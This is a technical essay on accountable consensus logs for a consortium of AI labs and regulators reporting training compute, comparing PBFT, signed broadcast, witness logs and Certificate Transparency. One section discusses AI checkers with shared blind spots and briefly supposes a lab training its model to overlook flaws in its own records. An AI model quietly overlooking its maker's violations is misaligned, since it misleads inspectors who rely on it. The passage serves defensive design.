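Proving that someone blocked an entry is much harder than proving that someone lied. *SoK* (2026), a survey of Tendermint designs, explains that nobody can tell a vote a member withheld from one the network lost. The ledger by Shamis and colleagues assigns no blame for stalls. They suggest that members could also send their requests to an outside enforcer, which would watch the protocol and blame the servers if no receipt appeared by a deadline.

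Two other works try to produce formal proof that a member is stalling the log. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) shows how to identify such members, but it assumes a more reliable network than PBFT does, and it proves that identifying them is impossible if the network is too unreliable or the attackers too strong. In *Vigil* (2026), members accuse those who stay silent, and accusations from more than half of the members form a certificate that outsiders can check. With seven members, a certificate requires four accusers, so three conspirators could not frame anyone. This method also works only while messages arrive on time.

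A government that controls a cable can make sure that they don't. The consortium would probably have to rely on voting patterns instead. If, for weeks, A, B and R1 vote within a second on every entry except C's, inspectors can start asking questions without a mathematical proof.

### Proof of guilt after a split

A split leaves better evidence, because somebody has to sign two conflicting statements. If both versions won under the same leader, the culprits' names appear in both sets of votes. If the leader changed in between, the evidence is less obvious. Sheng and colleagues worked out how to find it in signed PBFT. Suppose A, B and R1 are conspiring:

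1. With B as leader, A, B, R1, R2 and U1 sign commits for the 4,000 version of hour 300. R2 accepts it.
2. The members replace B with C. C hears from A, B, R1 and U2, and adds its own message. C and U2 truthfully report that they have no certificate for 4,000. A, B and R1 hide theirs.
3. C therefore proposes the 9,000 version. A, B, R1, C and U2 vote for it, and C and U2 accept it.
4. An inspector compares the commits from step 1 with the messages from step 2. A, B and R1 signed both, so they committed to 4,000 and then concealed it from the new leader.

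The inspector needs R2's certificate and one copy of the message C used to take over as leader. A single honest member can supply that message if it has kept a copy. The table gives the results for seven members.

| Protocol | Faulty members | Culprits that a split exposes |
|---|---:|---|
| PBFT with signed votes | 3 or 4 | At least 3 |
| PBFT with signed votes | 5 or more | Possibly none |
| PBFT with authentication codes | 3 or more | Possibly none |
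| HotStuff, if each vote names the view of the earlier certificate it relies on | 3 or 4 | At least 3 |
| HotStuff, if votes carry no such information | 3 or more | Possibly only 1 |
| Any protocol that relies on timely messages to tolerate 3 faults | 4 or more | Possibly only 1 |

If there are five conspirators, they may hold every copy of the new leader's message and can withhold them all. The two honest members then have only two certificates from different views. These alone don't prove that anyone cheated, because an honest member may vote for a second version after seeing a later certificate for it.

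The HotStuff rows differ by one small field in each vote. That field doesn't affect safety or speed while the protocol is working, so a designer could easily leave it out. The last row is another argument against planning for three faults on the assumption that messages are never late. Besides weakening the log, that plan would expose fewer of the people responsible for a split.

The voting rule based on a list of sets has a similar weakness. Two of its quorums may share only U1 and U2, so a split might expose just those two.

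Shamis and colleagues go further and assign blame even if every member misbehaves. In their system, members give outsiders signed receipts for entries. If two receipts contradict each other, an auditor demands the ledger for that period and replays it between two checkpoints. This identifies at least a third of the members as having signed contradictory statements. If the members fail to produce the ledger, they are penalized for that instead. The method depends on outsiders keeping their receipts, because without them an auditor would have nothing to check the ledger against if all seven members conspired.

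It also depends on an enforcer, such as a court, that can punish members and compel them to hand over the ledger. R1 could do this to A and B, and R2 could do it to C, but nobody could do it to R1 or R2. Between two states, proof of guilt would mainly give the injured side something to publish and a reason to leave the agreement. That may deter a government that wants the agreement to last, but hardly one that already plans to break it.

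None of these methods exposes members who tell everyone the same lie, for example if R1 confirmed a false measurement by A.

### Shared mistakes

Honest members can also fail together, and writing their software separately gives only limited protection. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. It also cites evidence that programs written by language models tend to contain similar errors. If all seven members used the same AI model to write their software, all seven programs might have the same bug.

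A mistake in a protocol would affect every correct implementation. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, October 2026) reports four previously unknown flaws in published protocols, which an AI system found while writing formal specifications and computer-checked proofs in the language Lean. Two were in optimisations from the EPaxos Revisited protocol and allowed servers to carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. The other two were in Bodega. One let a reader see a new value and then find it missing on a later read. The other, in Bodega's software, could make it carry out a write twice if the sender retried after a delay.

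Both protocols tolerate only crashes, so these flaws do not affect PBFT or its relatives. The example is still worrying because researchers had examined the published designs and missed the errors. Burgelin and colleagues also mention AGORA, a system whose AI agents examined the code of four protocols and found 15 new logic errors. Two of the four, HotStuff and Bullshark, are Byzantine protocols.

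The same tools make checking cheaper. Burgelin and colleagues had their system design, test and verify a new crash-tolerant protocol in about 24 hours for an estimated $199. Most of the computation went into verification. *Dugong* (2026) covers eight published protocols from a newer Byzantine family in about 125,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and people reviewed the definitions and theorem statements by hand.

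That division of labour would suit the consortium. Each member could run the proof checker on its own machines, so R2 would not have to take the word of R1's experts that a proof is correct. The members would still have to agree that the specification describes what they want and that their programs follow it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), which surveys more than 20 verified protocols, found that this gap between specification and software persists. It also found that researchers verify safety far more often than liveness, so a protocol that has been proved safe could still get stuck.

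### When AI models do the checking

An auditor with thousands of entries to examine will probably have an AI model read them first. He and Yu's honest quorum problem arises when such models also decide how members vote. A member can follow the protocol perfectly, signing one vote per position and answering on time, and still approve an entry it should have rejected. If several members use similar models, prompts or sources, they may all make the same mistake and produce a valid certificate for an invalid entry.

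Suppose two members of the seven-member consortium are dishonest and want to get a false entry accepted. They need three more votes, which they get if three of the five honest members use the same model and it misses the problem. If two members are instead silent, the log needs all five remaining votes to accept a valid entry, so it stops if a model wrongly rejects the entry for just one honest member.

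Using different models helps, as long as their errors differ. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), He and Yu tested AI checkers on 500 scenarios involving changes to cloud systems. A single checker approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel with different models and roles, some of which had a veto, approved 0.3%. If three checkers each missed 18.5% of unsafe changes, all three would miss the same change only 0.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but up to 18.5% of the time if they were copies of one model. The test involved cloud systems, so the rates for training records may be quite different.

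Labs A, B and C might also make the best models. If U1 used A's model to examine A's records, it would have to consider whether A had trained the model to overlook something. Using C's model instead would expose A's records to a rival's product.

Members can keep most of this risk out of the agreement itself by voting only on the formal checks and using AI models only to look for grounds for a later objection. A shared blind spot could then cause every member to miss a false report, but it couldn't stop or split the log.

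## Simpler logs that need less than full agreement

PBFT puts every entry into one order that all seven members share, but most entries in a training log don't need that. When lab A and lab C each report their compute for hour 300, the order of the two reports doesn't matter. The members only have to be sure that lab A shows everyone the same report, which doesn't require a leader, timers or view changes. A few kinds of entry do need a common order, such as bookings of chips that two labs share and changes to the list of members.

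### Why a sole owner needs no agreement

The main theoretical result comes from research on digital payments. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proves that if each account has a single owner, participants don't all have to agree on one order of payments to stop someone from spending the same money twice. Many designers had believed that this agreement was necessary. Each owner orders its own payments, and everyone else only checks that the balance covers each one.

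An object's consensus number is the largest number of computers that can reach agreement using that object and ordinary shared memory. For accounts with one owner each, it is 1, so the accounts don't help even two computers agree. If $k$ owners can all withdraw from one account, the number rises to $k$.

When several labs share an account, running it correctly is at least as hard as reaching agreement, because the labs can use the account to agree. Suppose labs A, B and C, numbered 1, 2 and 3, share an account that holds six units. Each lab writes down a proposal and then tries to withdraw six units minus its own number, so A asks for five, B for four and C for three. Any two of these withdrawals add up to at least seven, so only the first one succeeds. The remaining balance is the winner's number, so all three labs can identify the winner and adopt its proposal.

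In a training log, lab A's chain of hourly records is like an account that only A owns. A decides what goes into the records for hours 300 and 301, and the other members make only formal checks. A might sign two versions of the same hour's record, which is like spending the same money twice, so the members must ensure that they accept at most one.

Entries can still refer to one another where their sequence matters. In the protocol by Guerraoui and colleagues, each payment lists the incoming payments it depends on, and everyone processes those first. The consortium could use the same method if regulator R1 ordered A to pause a run. A's next entry would have to include the hash of R1's order, proving that A wrote the entry after seeing the order.

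### Signed broadcast with seven members

In a signed broadcast, the lab collects the votes itself:

1. A signs the batch root for hour 300 and sends it to the other six members.
2. Each member checks the entry and makes sure that it hasn't already signed a different one for that hour. It then signs the entry's hash and returns the signature to A.
3. Once A has five signatures, including its own, it sends them to the other six members as a certificate. A member accepts the entry when the certificate arrives.

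The three steps take six messages each, for a total of 18. PBFT takes 84, plus the six that A needs to submit the entry. The saving in bytes is smaller because every certificate contains five signatures. With ML-DSA-65 signatures, a broadcast takes about 140 kilobytes, compared with 290 for PBFT. With a hundred members, a broadcast would need 297 messages and 23 megabytes per entry, compared with 19,800 messages and 67 megabytes for PBFT.

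Either amount is trivial for hourly reports from seven members. The more useful gain is that no leader can delay A's entry. A needs replies from any four other members and can wait for them as long as necessary. The proof by Fischer and colleagues that no protocol can guarantee a decision doesn't apply here, because a broadcast doesn't have to produce a result when the sender is dishonest.

The fault limit stays the same, because A still needs five of the seven signatures. With two dishonest helpers, A could get certificates for two versions of hour 300, just as three dishonest parties could split a PBFT log.

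A dishonest lab can also block its own log. Suppose that for hour 300, A sends an entry reporting 4,000 GPU-hours to B, R1 and U1, and one reporting 9,000 to C, R2 and U2. Each version gets four signatures, including A's. Honest members won't sign a second version, so neither can get the fifth signature it needs. Hour 300 and every later hour stay empty, because each entry has to link to the one before. In PBFT, a new leader would get the members to settle on one version or on a null entry.

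Payment systems can tolerate this weakness, because a cheat who jams an account locks up only its own money. A lab might jam its log deliberately to avoid reporting. But its two signatures would prove that it had signed conflicting reports, and the consortium could respond with an inspection. The logs of B and C would continue to work. An honest lab could jam its log by accident if it restored a server from a backup and signed hour 300 again with a different random number. To restart a jammed log, the members would have to agree on a new starting point.

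The other weakness is that some members may never hear about an entry. If A and B are dishonest, A can collect signatures from B, C, R1 and U1 and send the certificate only to them. R2 and U2 learn nothing, and A can do the same for hour 301. Researchers call this weaker guarantee consistent broadcast. Reliable broadcast also guarantees that if one honest member accepts an entry, all honest members eventually do.

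Members can turn consistent broadcast into reliable broadcast by forwarding certificates. If each of the six recipients sends the certificate to the other five, this adds 30 messages and about 500 kilobytes, and the broadcast would use more data than PBFT. Members would send less data if they compared once a day which hours they hold for each lab and asked for any that are missing.

Guerraoui and colleagues tested a broadcast-based payment system on up to 100 computers. Even with a simple form of broadcast, it handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments per second as a system based on agreement, and it cut the delay by up to half.

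*Investigating Distributed Ledger-Based Accounting Systems for Nonproliferation* (Baker, Pattengale and colleagues, 2017) had already sketched a similar system for arms control, meant to avoid relying on a central monitoring agency that might be offline, mistaken or compromised. A country sends a declaration to several randomly chosen treaty members, which check it against their own copies of the ledger and return signatures. The country then publishes the declaration and the signatures to everyone. The sketch sets no minimum number of signatures, which a real system would need. If signatures from three other members were enough, A could get one version signed by B, R1 and U1 and another by C, R2 and U2, even if all six signers were honest.

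### A log with witnesses

Certificate Transparency is probably the best-known log that works without agreement. When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks the website's identity using a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, an attacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates, which were used to intercept traffic from Iran. Since 2018, Chrome and Apple have required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

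In this system, the authorities write the entries and other organisations may run the logs. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes newer logs in which one organisation does both, such as Google's record of software packages for the Go programming language. These logs also protect better against an operator that shows different versions to different people. A lab that logs its own training is in much the same position as Google.

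The protection comes from witnesses, which sign the latest state of a log after checking that nothing earlier has changed. With A as the operator and the other six members as witnesses, it works like this:

1. A adds the batch root for hour 300 to a hash tree of all its entries. It signs the tree's root and the number of entries, which together form the tree head.
2. A sends the tree head to the witnesses with a consistency proof. For a run with 1,680 entries, the proof is at most a dozen hashes, and it shows that the new tree contains the whole of the old one, unchanged and in the same order.
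3. Each witness checks that the new tree head extends the last one it signed for A, then signs it and returns the signature.
4. A publishes the tree head with five signatures, including its own. An inspector who wants to check hour 300 gets the entry from A, along with the hashes that connect it to the tree head.
5. From time to time, the witnesses compare tree heads. If R1 and U2 have tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots, A's signatures prove that it kept two versions.

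Collecting the signatures takes 12 messages. A full comparison among the six witnesses takes another 30, but once a day would probably be enough.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* says that one witness is enough to show that nobody has changed earlier entries, but that ruling out two versions of the log takes several. For the consortium, requiring five signatures prevents a split as long as at most two members are faulty. If inspectors accepted three signatures, A could continue logging when it could reach only two witnesses. But A could also maintain two versions of the log, one signed by C and R1 and the other by R2 and U2, until those witnesses compared their tree heads.

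Witnesses need few resources because they don't look at the entries and store only the last tree head, but they can't restore a lost log. If A's storage failed, or A pretended that it had, the witnesses could prove that a log had existed but not show what was in it. The log of a complete run takes up only about 420 kilobytes, so the members might as well keep full copies. The design then becomes almost the same as signed broadcast, and a dishonest lab can jam its log in the same way.

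An attacker can also deceive readers. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes an attacker who controls a reader's network connection, blocks all the honest witnesses and lets only a dishonest one through. Requiring five signatures protects an inspector against false entries, again assuming at most two members are faulty, but the attacker can still stop the inspector from reading anything.

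Some designs leave out the witnesses. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a log of licences that allow AI companies to use publishers' content. One broker keeps the ledger and publishes signed tree heads. The paper argues that this is as verifiable as a blockchain and avoids the overhead of agreement, but it also treats the broker as trusted. A dishonest broker could show a publisher one tree and an AI company another. The design also can't prove that a company has reported everything it did with the content. Rival labs using such a log would need witnesses to deal with conflicting trees, and they still couldn't prove that each lab had reported everything.

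### Certificate Transparency's successes and failures

Certificate Transparency lists two cases from 2017 in which its logs exposed serious misconduct. The Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates, and the US authority Symantec had wrongly issued thousands. Browsers later stopped trusting both.

The logs also helped in October 2026, after attackers hijacked domains under the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. The Chrome team used the logs to find other affected organisations and block the unauthorised certificates, according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026). CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the logs revealed 32 of these certificates.

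This success may not carry over to training logs. A website owner knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot a false one. Nobody outside A knows how many GPU-hours A's log should show for hour 300, so the consortium would still need billing records or inspections to check the entry.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025 and classed 16 of them as fatal.

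| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---:|---:|
| The log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data, had an inconsistent entry or had its key compromised | 3 | 3 |

Only one of the 23 failures was due to a security breach. In 2016 the Spanish operator Izenpe accidentally created two versions of its log by using the same key for a test log, and its real log was eventually disqualified. At least six failures, and probably ten, happened because logs issued promises to add certificates before adding them.

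One log, Yeti 2022, became unusable because a hardware fault or a cosmic ray flipped a single bit. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explained that the damage was in an entry's hash, so repairing it would have required finding data that matched the damaged hash, which is infeasible. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) said the failure would not affect web users at all.

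Losing a lab's log would be more serious than losing one of the web's logs. The web has many logs and can retire a broken one, but A has only one record of its run, which is another reason for members to keep full copies. The consortium should also expect a lab to sign two versions by accident sooner or later. Two signed versions prove that something went wrong at A, but an inspector still has to find out whether A meant to cheat.

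Ayer recommends that a log sign and store the new tree head before it confirms an entry. He also recommends storing entries as plain files instead of in a database, and using software that detects a reused key. He estimates that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

A log built to fail safely may refuse new entries, but it keeps the ones it has accepted. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that his log rejected most submissions for 30 minutes after traffic rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log lost none of the certificates it had accepted.

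Witnesses are less tested in practice. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run 15 dedicated witness devices, but one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. A consortium worried about collusion would have to count them as a single witness.

Witnesses may soon become much more common. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that builds logging into the certificates themselves. According to slides from Transparency.dev, an authority would log a certificate first and then collect signatures from witnesses and from mirrors, which keep full copies of the log. Quantum-safe signatures make a new format attractive because, according to the same slides, simply switching to the smallest version of ML-DSA would make log entries about eight times as large. Ristić (2026) says in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that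 Google's plan would put the new certificates into use by about the end of 2027. If that happens, the consortium could learn from a much larger system.

### Chips that change hands or serve two labs

A chip registry would list every advanced AI chip and track it from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to nuclear inspectors' accounting for uranium and describes it as achievable in the near term. Fewer than two dozen facilities made chips of this class in 2023, which makes tracking easier. One proposal would put the serial numbers on a blockchain.

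Ordinary sales don't require agreement. If A alone owns 4,000 chips and sells them to B, A records the sale in its own log. A can't sell them to C as well, because all the members see the same log and reject the second sale. When B first uses the chips, its entry refers to A's.

Shared chips are harder to handle with separate logs because the parties need a common order for their bookings. Suppose A and B rent the same 4,000 chips and may each book any free hour. Both book hour 300, each in its own log. Anyone who compares the logs can see the conflict, but if the hour goes to whoever booked first, the logs don't show who that was.

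Guerraoui and colleagues showed that only the owners of a shared account need to agree, so C's records would not depend on A and B. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) lets the owners choose how they reach agreement, and nobody else has to trust their method. But it assumes the owners trust one another, which rival labs don't. Two labs on their own also can't tolerate even one fault, so they would do better to send their bookings to all seven members. More simply, the cloud company that owns the chips could assign the hours in its own log, which would give the bookings a single writer again.

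Counting chips twice can hide undeclared work. If A and B both report using the same 4,000 chips in hour 300, the totals may add up even though another 4,000 chips were doing undeclared work. The members don't need a common order to catch this. R1 can compare A's and B's chip lists, and an auditor trusted by both sides can compare A's list with C's.

Hardware could make these comparisons more reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed guard processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that would count operations and prevent anyone from counting them twice. Nobody has built one yet. Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The survey cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years to set up and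 run the servers.

### Approving runs and changing the members

The treaty proposals that require several parties to approve a large training run are at an earlier stage. Some would require every party to sign, and one would also allow a majority of governments to decide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the idea speculative and notes that no prototype exists. Designers still have to work out who chooses the signatories, how the signatories manage their keys and what happens if one doesn't respond.

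Collecting the approvals is no harder than a signed broadcast, because lab A can gather the required signatures in any order. The order of applications matters when approving one affects another. Suppose the treaty allows two large runs at a time, one is already under way, and labs A and C both apply for the remaining place. If R1 and U1 sign for A while R2 and U2 sign for C, neither lab gets all the signatures it needs. The members therefore have to agree on which application to consider first.

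The same is true if members can withdraw their approval. R1 might approve a run on Monday and withdraw that approval on Tuesday, the day A starts training. Whether A broke the rules depends on which of Tuesday's entries came first, and A and R1 would each have a reason to claim theirs did.

Members also have to agree on who the members are. Suppose two new auditors, U3 and U4, replace U1 and U2. B and R2 have switched to the new list, but C and R1 are still using the old one. A can then get two versions of hour 300 accepted:

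| Version | Members who sign | List of members |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPU-hours | A, C, R1, U1, U2 | Old |
| 9,000 GPU-hours | A, B, R2, U3, U4 | New |

Only A signed both, so one dishonest member has split its log. To prevent this, everyone must switch at the same point in every lab's log.

These decisions might come up only a few times a month. The consortium could use PBFT for them and signed broadcast for the hourly reports, so that a dispute about a new member wouldn't delay A's records. But the members would then have to write, check and maintain two protocols. If they need PBFT anyway, it may be simpler to use it for everything, since the traffic is so small. They could also avoid PBFT by requiring all seven members to sign every membership change, but then a single member could block its own removal.

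### SLAFKA and other nuclear ledgers

The nuclear industry has tested ledgers shared by operators and regulators, but only as prototypes. The best documented is SLAFKA, which the Finnish nuclear regulator STUK, the Stimson Center in Washington and the University of New South Wales launched in March 2020. STUK, the European Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency each keep their own accounts of Finland's nuclear material but don't compare the balances, so errors can go unnoticed for a long time.

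SLAFKA had six fictional members: two power companies, a waste repository, and a national, a regional and an international regulator. When a power company sent fuel to the repository, it recorded the shipment and the repository confirmed the receipt. According to Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*, a ledger could thus solve the problem of matching one site's shipments with another's receipts. Operators could see only their own material and anything on its way to them. The regulators could see everyone's material, but the international regulator saw less detail about its location.

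SLAFKA used Hyperledger Fabric, a toolkit for ledgers with a fixed membership. Fabric's ordering service puts transactions in sequence, and a consortium can choose which members must check each transaction. SLAFKA didn't use that option, so only the member that proposed a transaction checked it. The Stimson Center acknowledges that a member could, in theory, have approved its own invalid transaction.

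The ordering service did not protect against dishonest members either. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3* explains that every version before 3.0 tolerated only crashes, and SLAFKA predates 3.0. Barger, Manevich and colleagues note that version 2.0 used Raft, a protocol in which a leader copies each entry to the others and a majority must confirm it. A dishonest member running part of such a service could have shown the others different histories. This was acceptable for SLAFKA because its designers wanted to demonstrate how a ledger would work for its users and did not try to make it secure.

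Fabric 3.0 added SmartBFT, a protocol based on a simplified version of PBFT. It can add and remove members without stopping the log. LF Decentralized Trust recommends at least seven servers in production, the same number as in the consortium.

Most of SLAFKA's transactions may not have needed a common order, because each batch of material had one owner at a time. The exception was a mark showing that a regulator had verified a batch, which any transaction by the owner removed. If the regulator verified a batch just as the owner changed it, the batch could end up with or without the mark, depending on which came first. A training log can avoid this problem if the regulator includes the hash of the entry it inspected in its approval. If A later files a correction, the approval applies only to the original entry.

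SLAFKA also raised the question, which labs would face too, of when a ledger entry becomes an official report. Nuclear operators report once a month, after checking and correcting their figures, and a live ledger makes that point unclear. The Stimson Center suggests that a company could keep a private ledger for daily changes and send reconciled figures to the shared one. A lab could likewise file corrected totals later, as long as it still committed to its raw records every hour.

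Finland is bound by the EU's nuclear rules, so a working version would have to be regional. The team planned to demonstrate SLAFKA to Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, but couldn't do so in person because of the pandemic. A later article in Nuclear Engineering International still lists SLAFKA as a proof of concept, along with a 2020 trial that tracked low-level waste at Sellafield in Britain. The article mentions no regular use of either, even though its author, Cindy Vestergaard, worked on SLAFKA and now promotes such ledgers at the company behind the Sellafield trial.

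*The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier prototype that was closer to a consortium of rival states. It tested a ledger with two countries' accounting systems and their national and international regulators. These projects suggest that operators and regulators could share a ledger without revealing everything to one another, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a member lies.

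### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs with seven members. The message counts include sending the entry to the other members, and a lab's own signature is one of the five or three required.

| Design | Faults tolerated | Messages per entry | Network splits four against three | Suitable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed broadcast | 2 | 18 | Labs collect the signatures they can and get the rest later | Hourly batch roots, declarations, sales of chips by a sole owner |
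| Signed broadcast with forwarding | 2 | 48 | Same as above | The same entries, if every honest member must receive them |
| Witnesses, five signatures | 2 | 12, plus 30 for each comparison | Labs keep adding entries but can't get five signatures until the links return | Hourly batch roots that mainly inspectors read |
| Witnesses, three signatures | None, but comparisons can expose a split later | 12, plus 30 for each comparison | Labs on both sides continue | Temporary records during an outage |
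| Raft | 3 crashes, but no lies | About 12, plus up to 6 to submit the entry | The side with four members continues | Records shared by members that trust one another |
| PBFT | 2 | 90 | The log stops until the links return | Bookings of shared chips, limited or revocable approvals, changes of membership |
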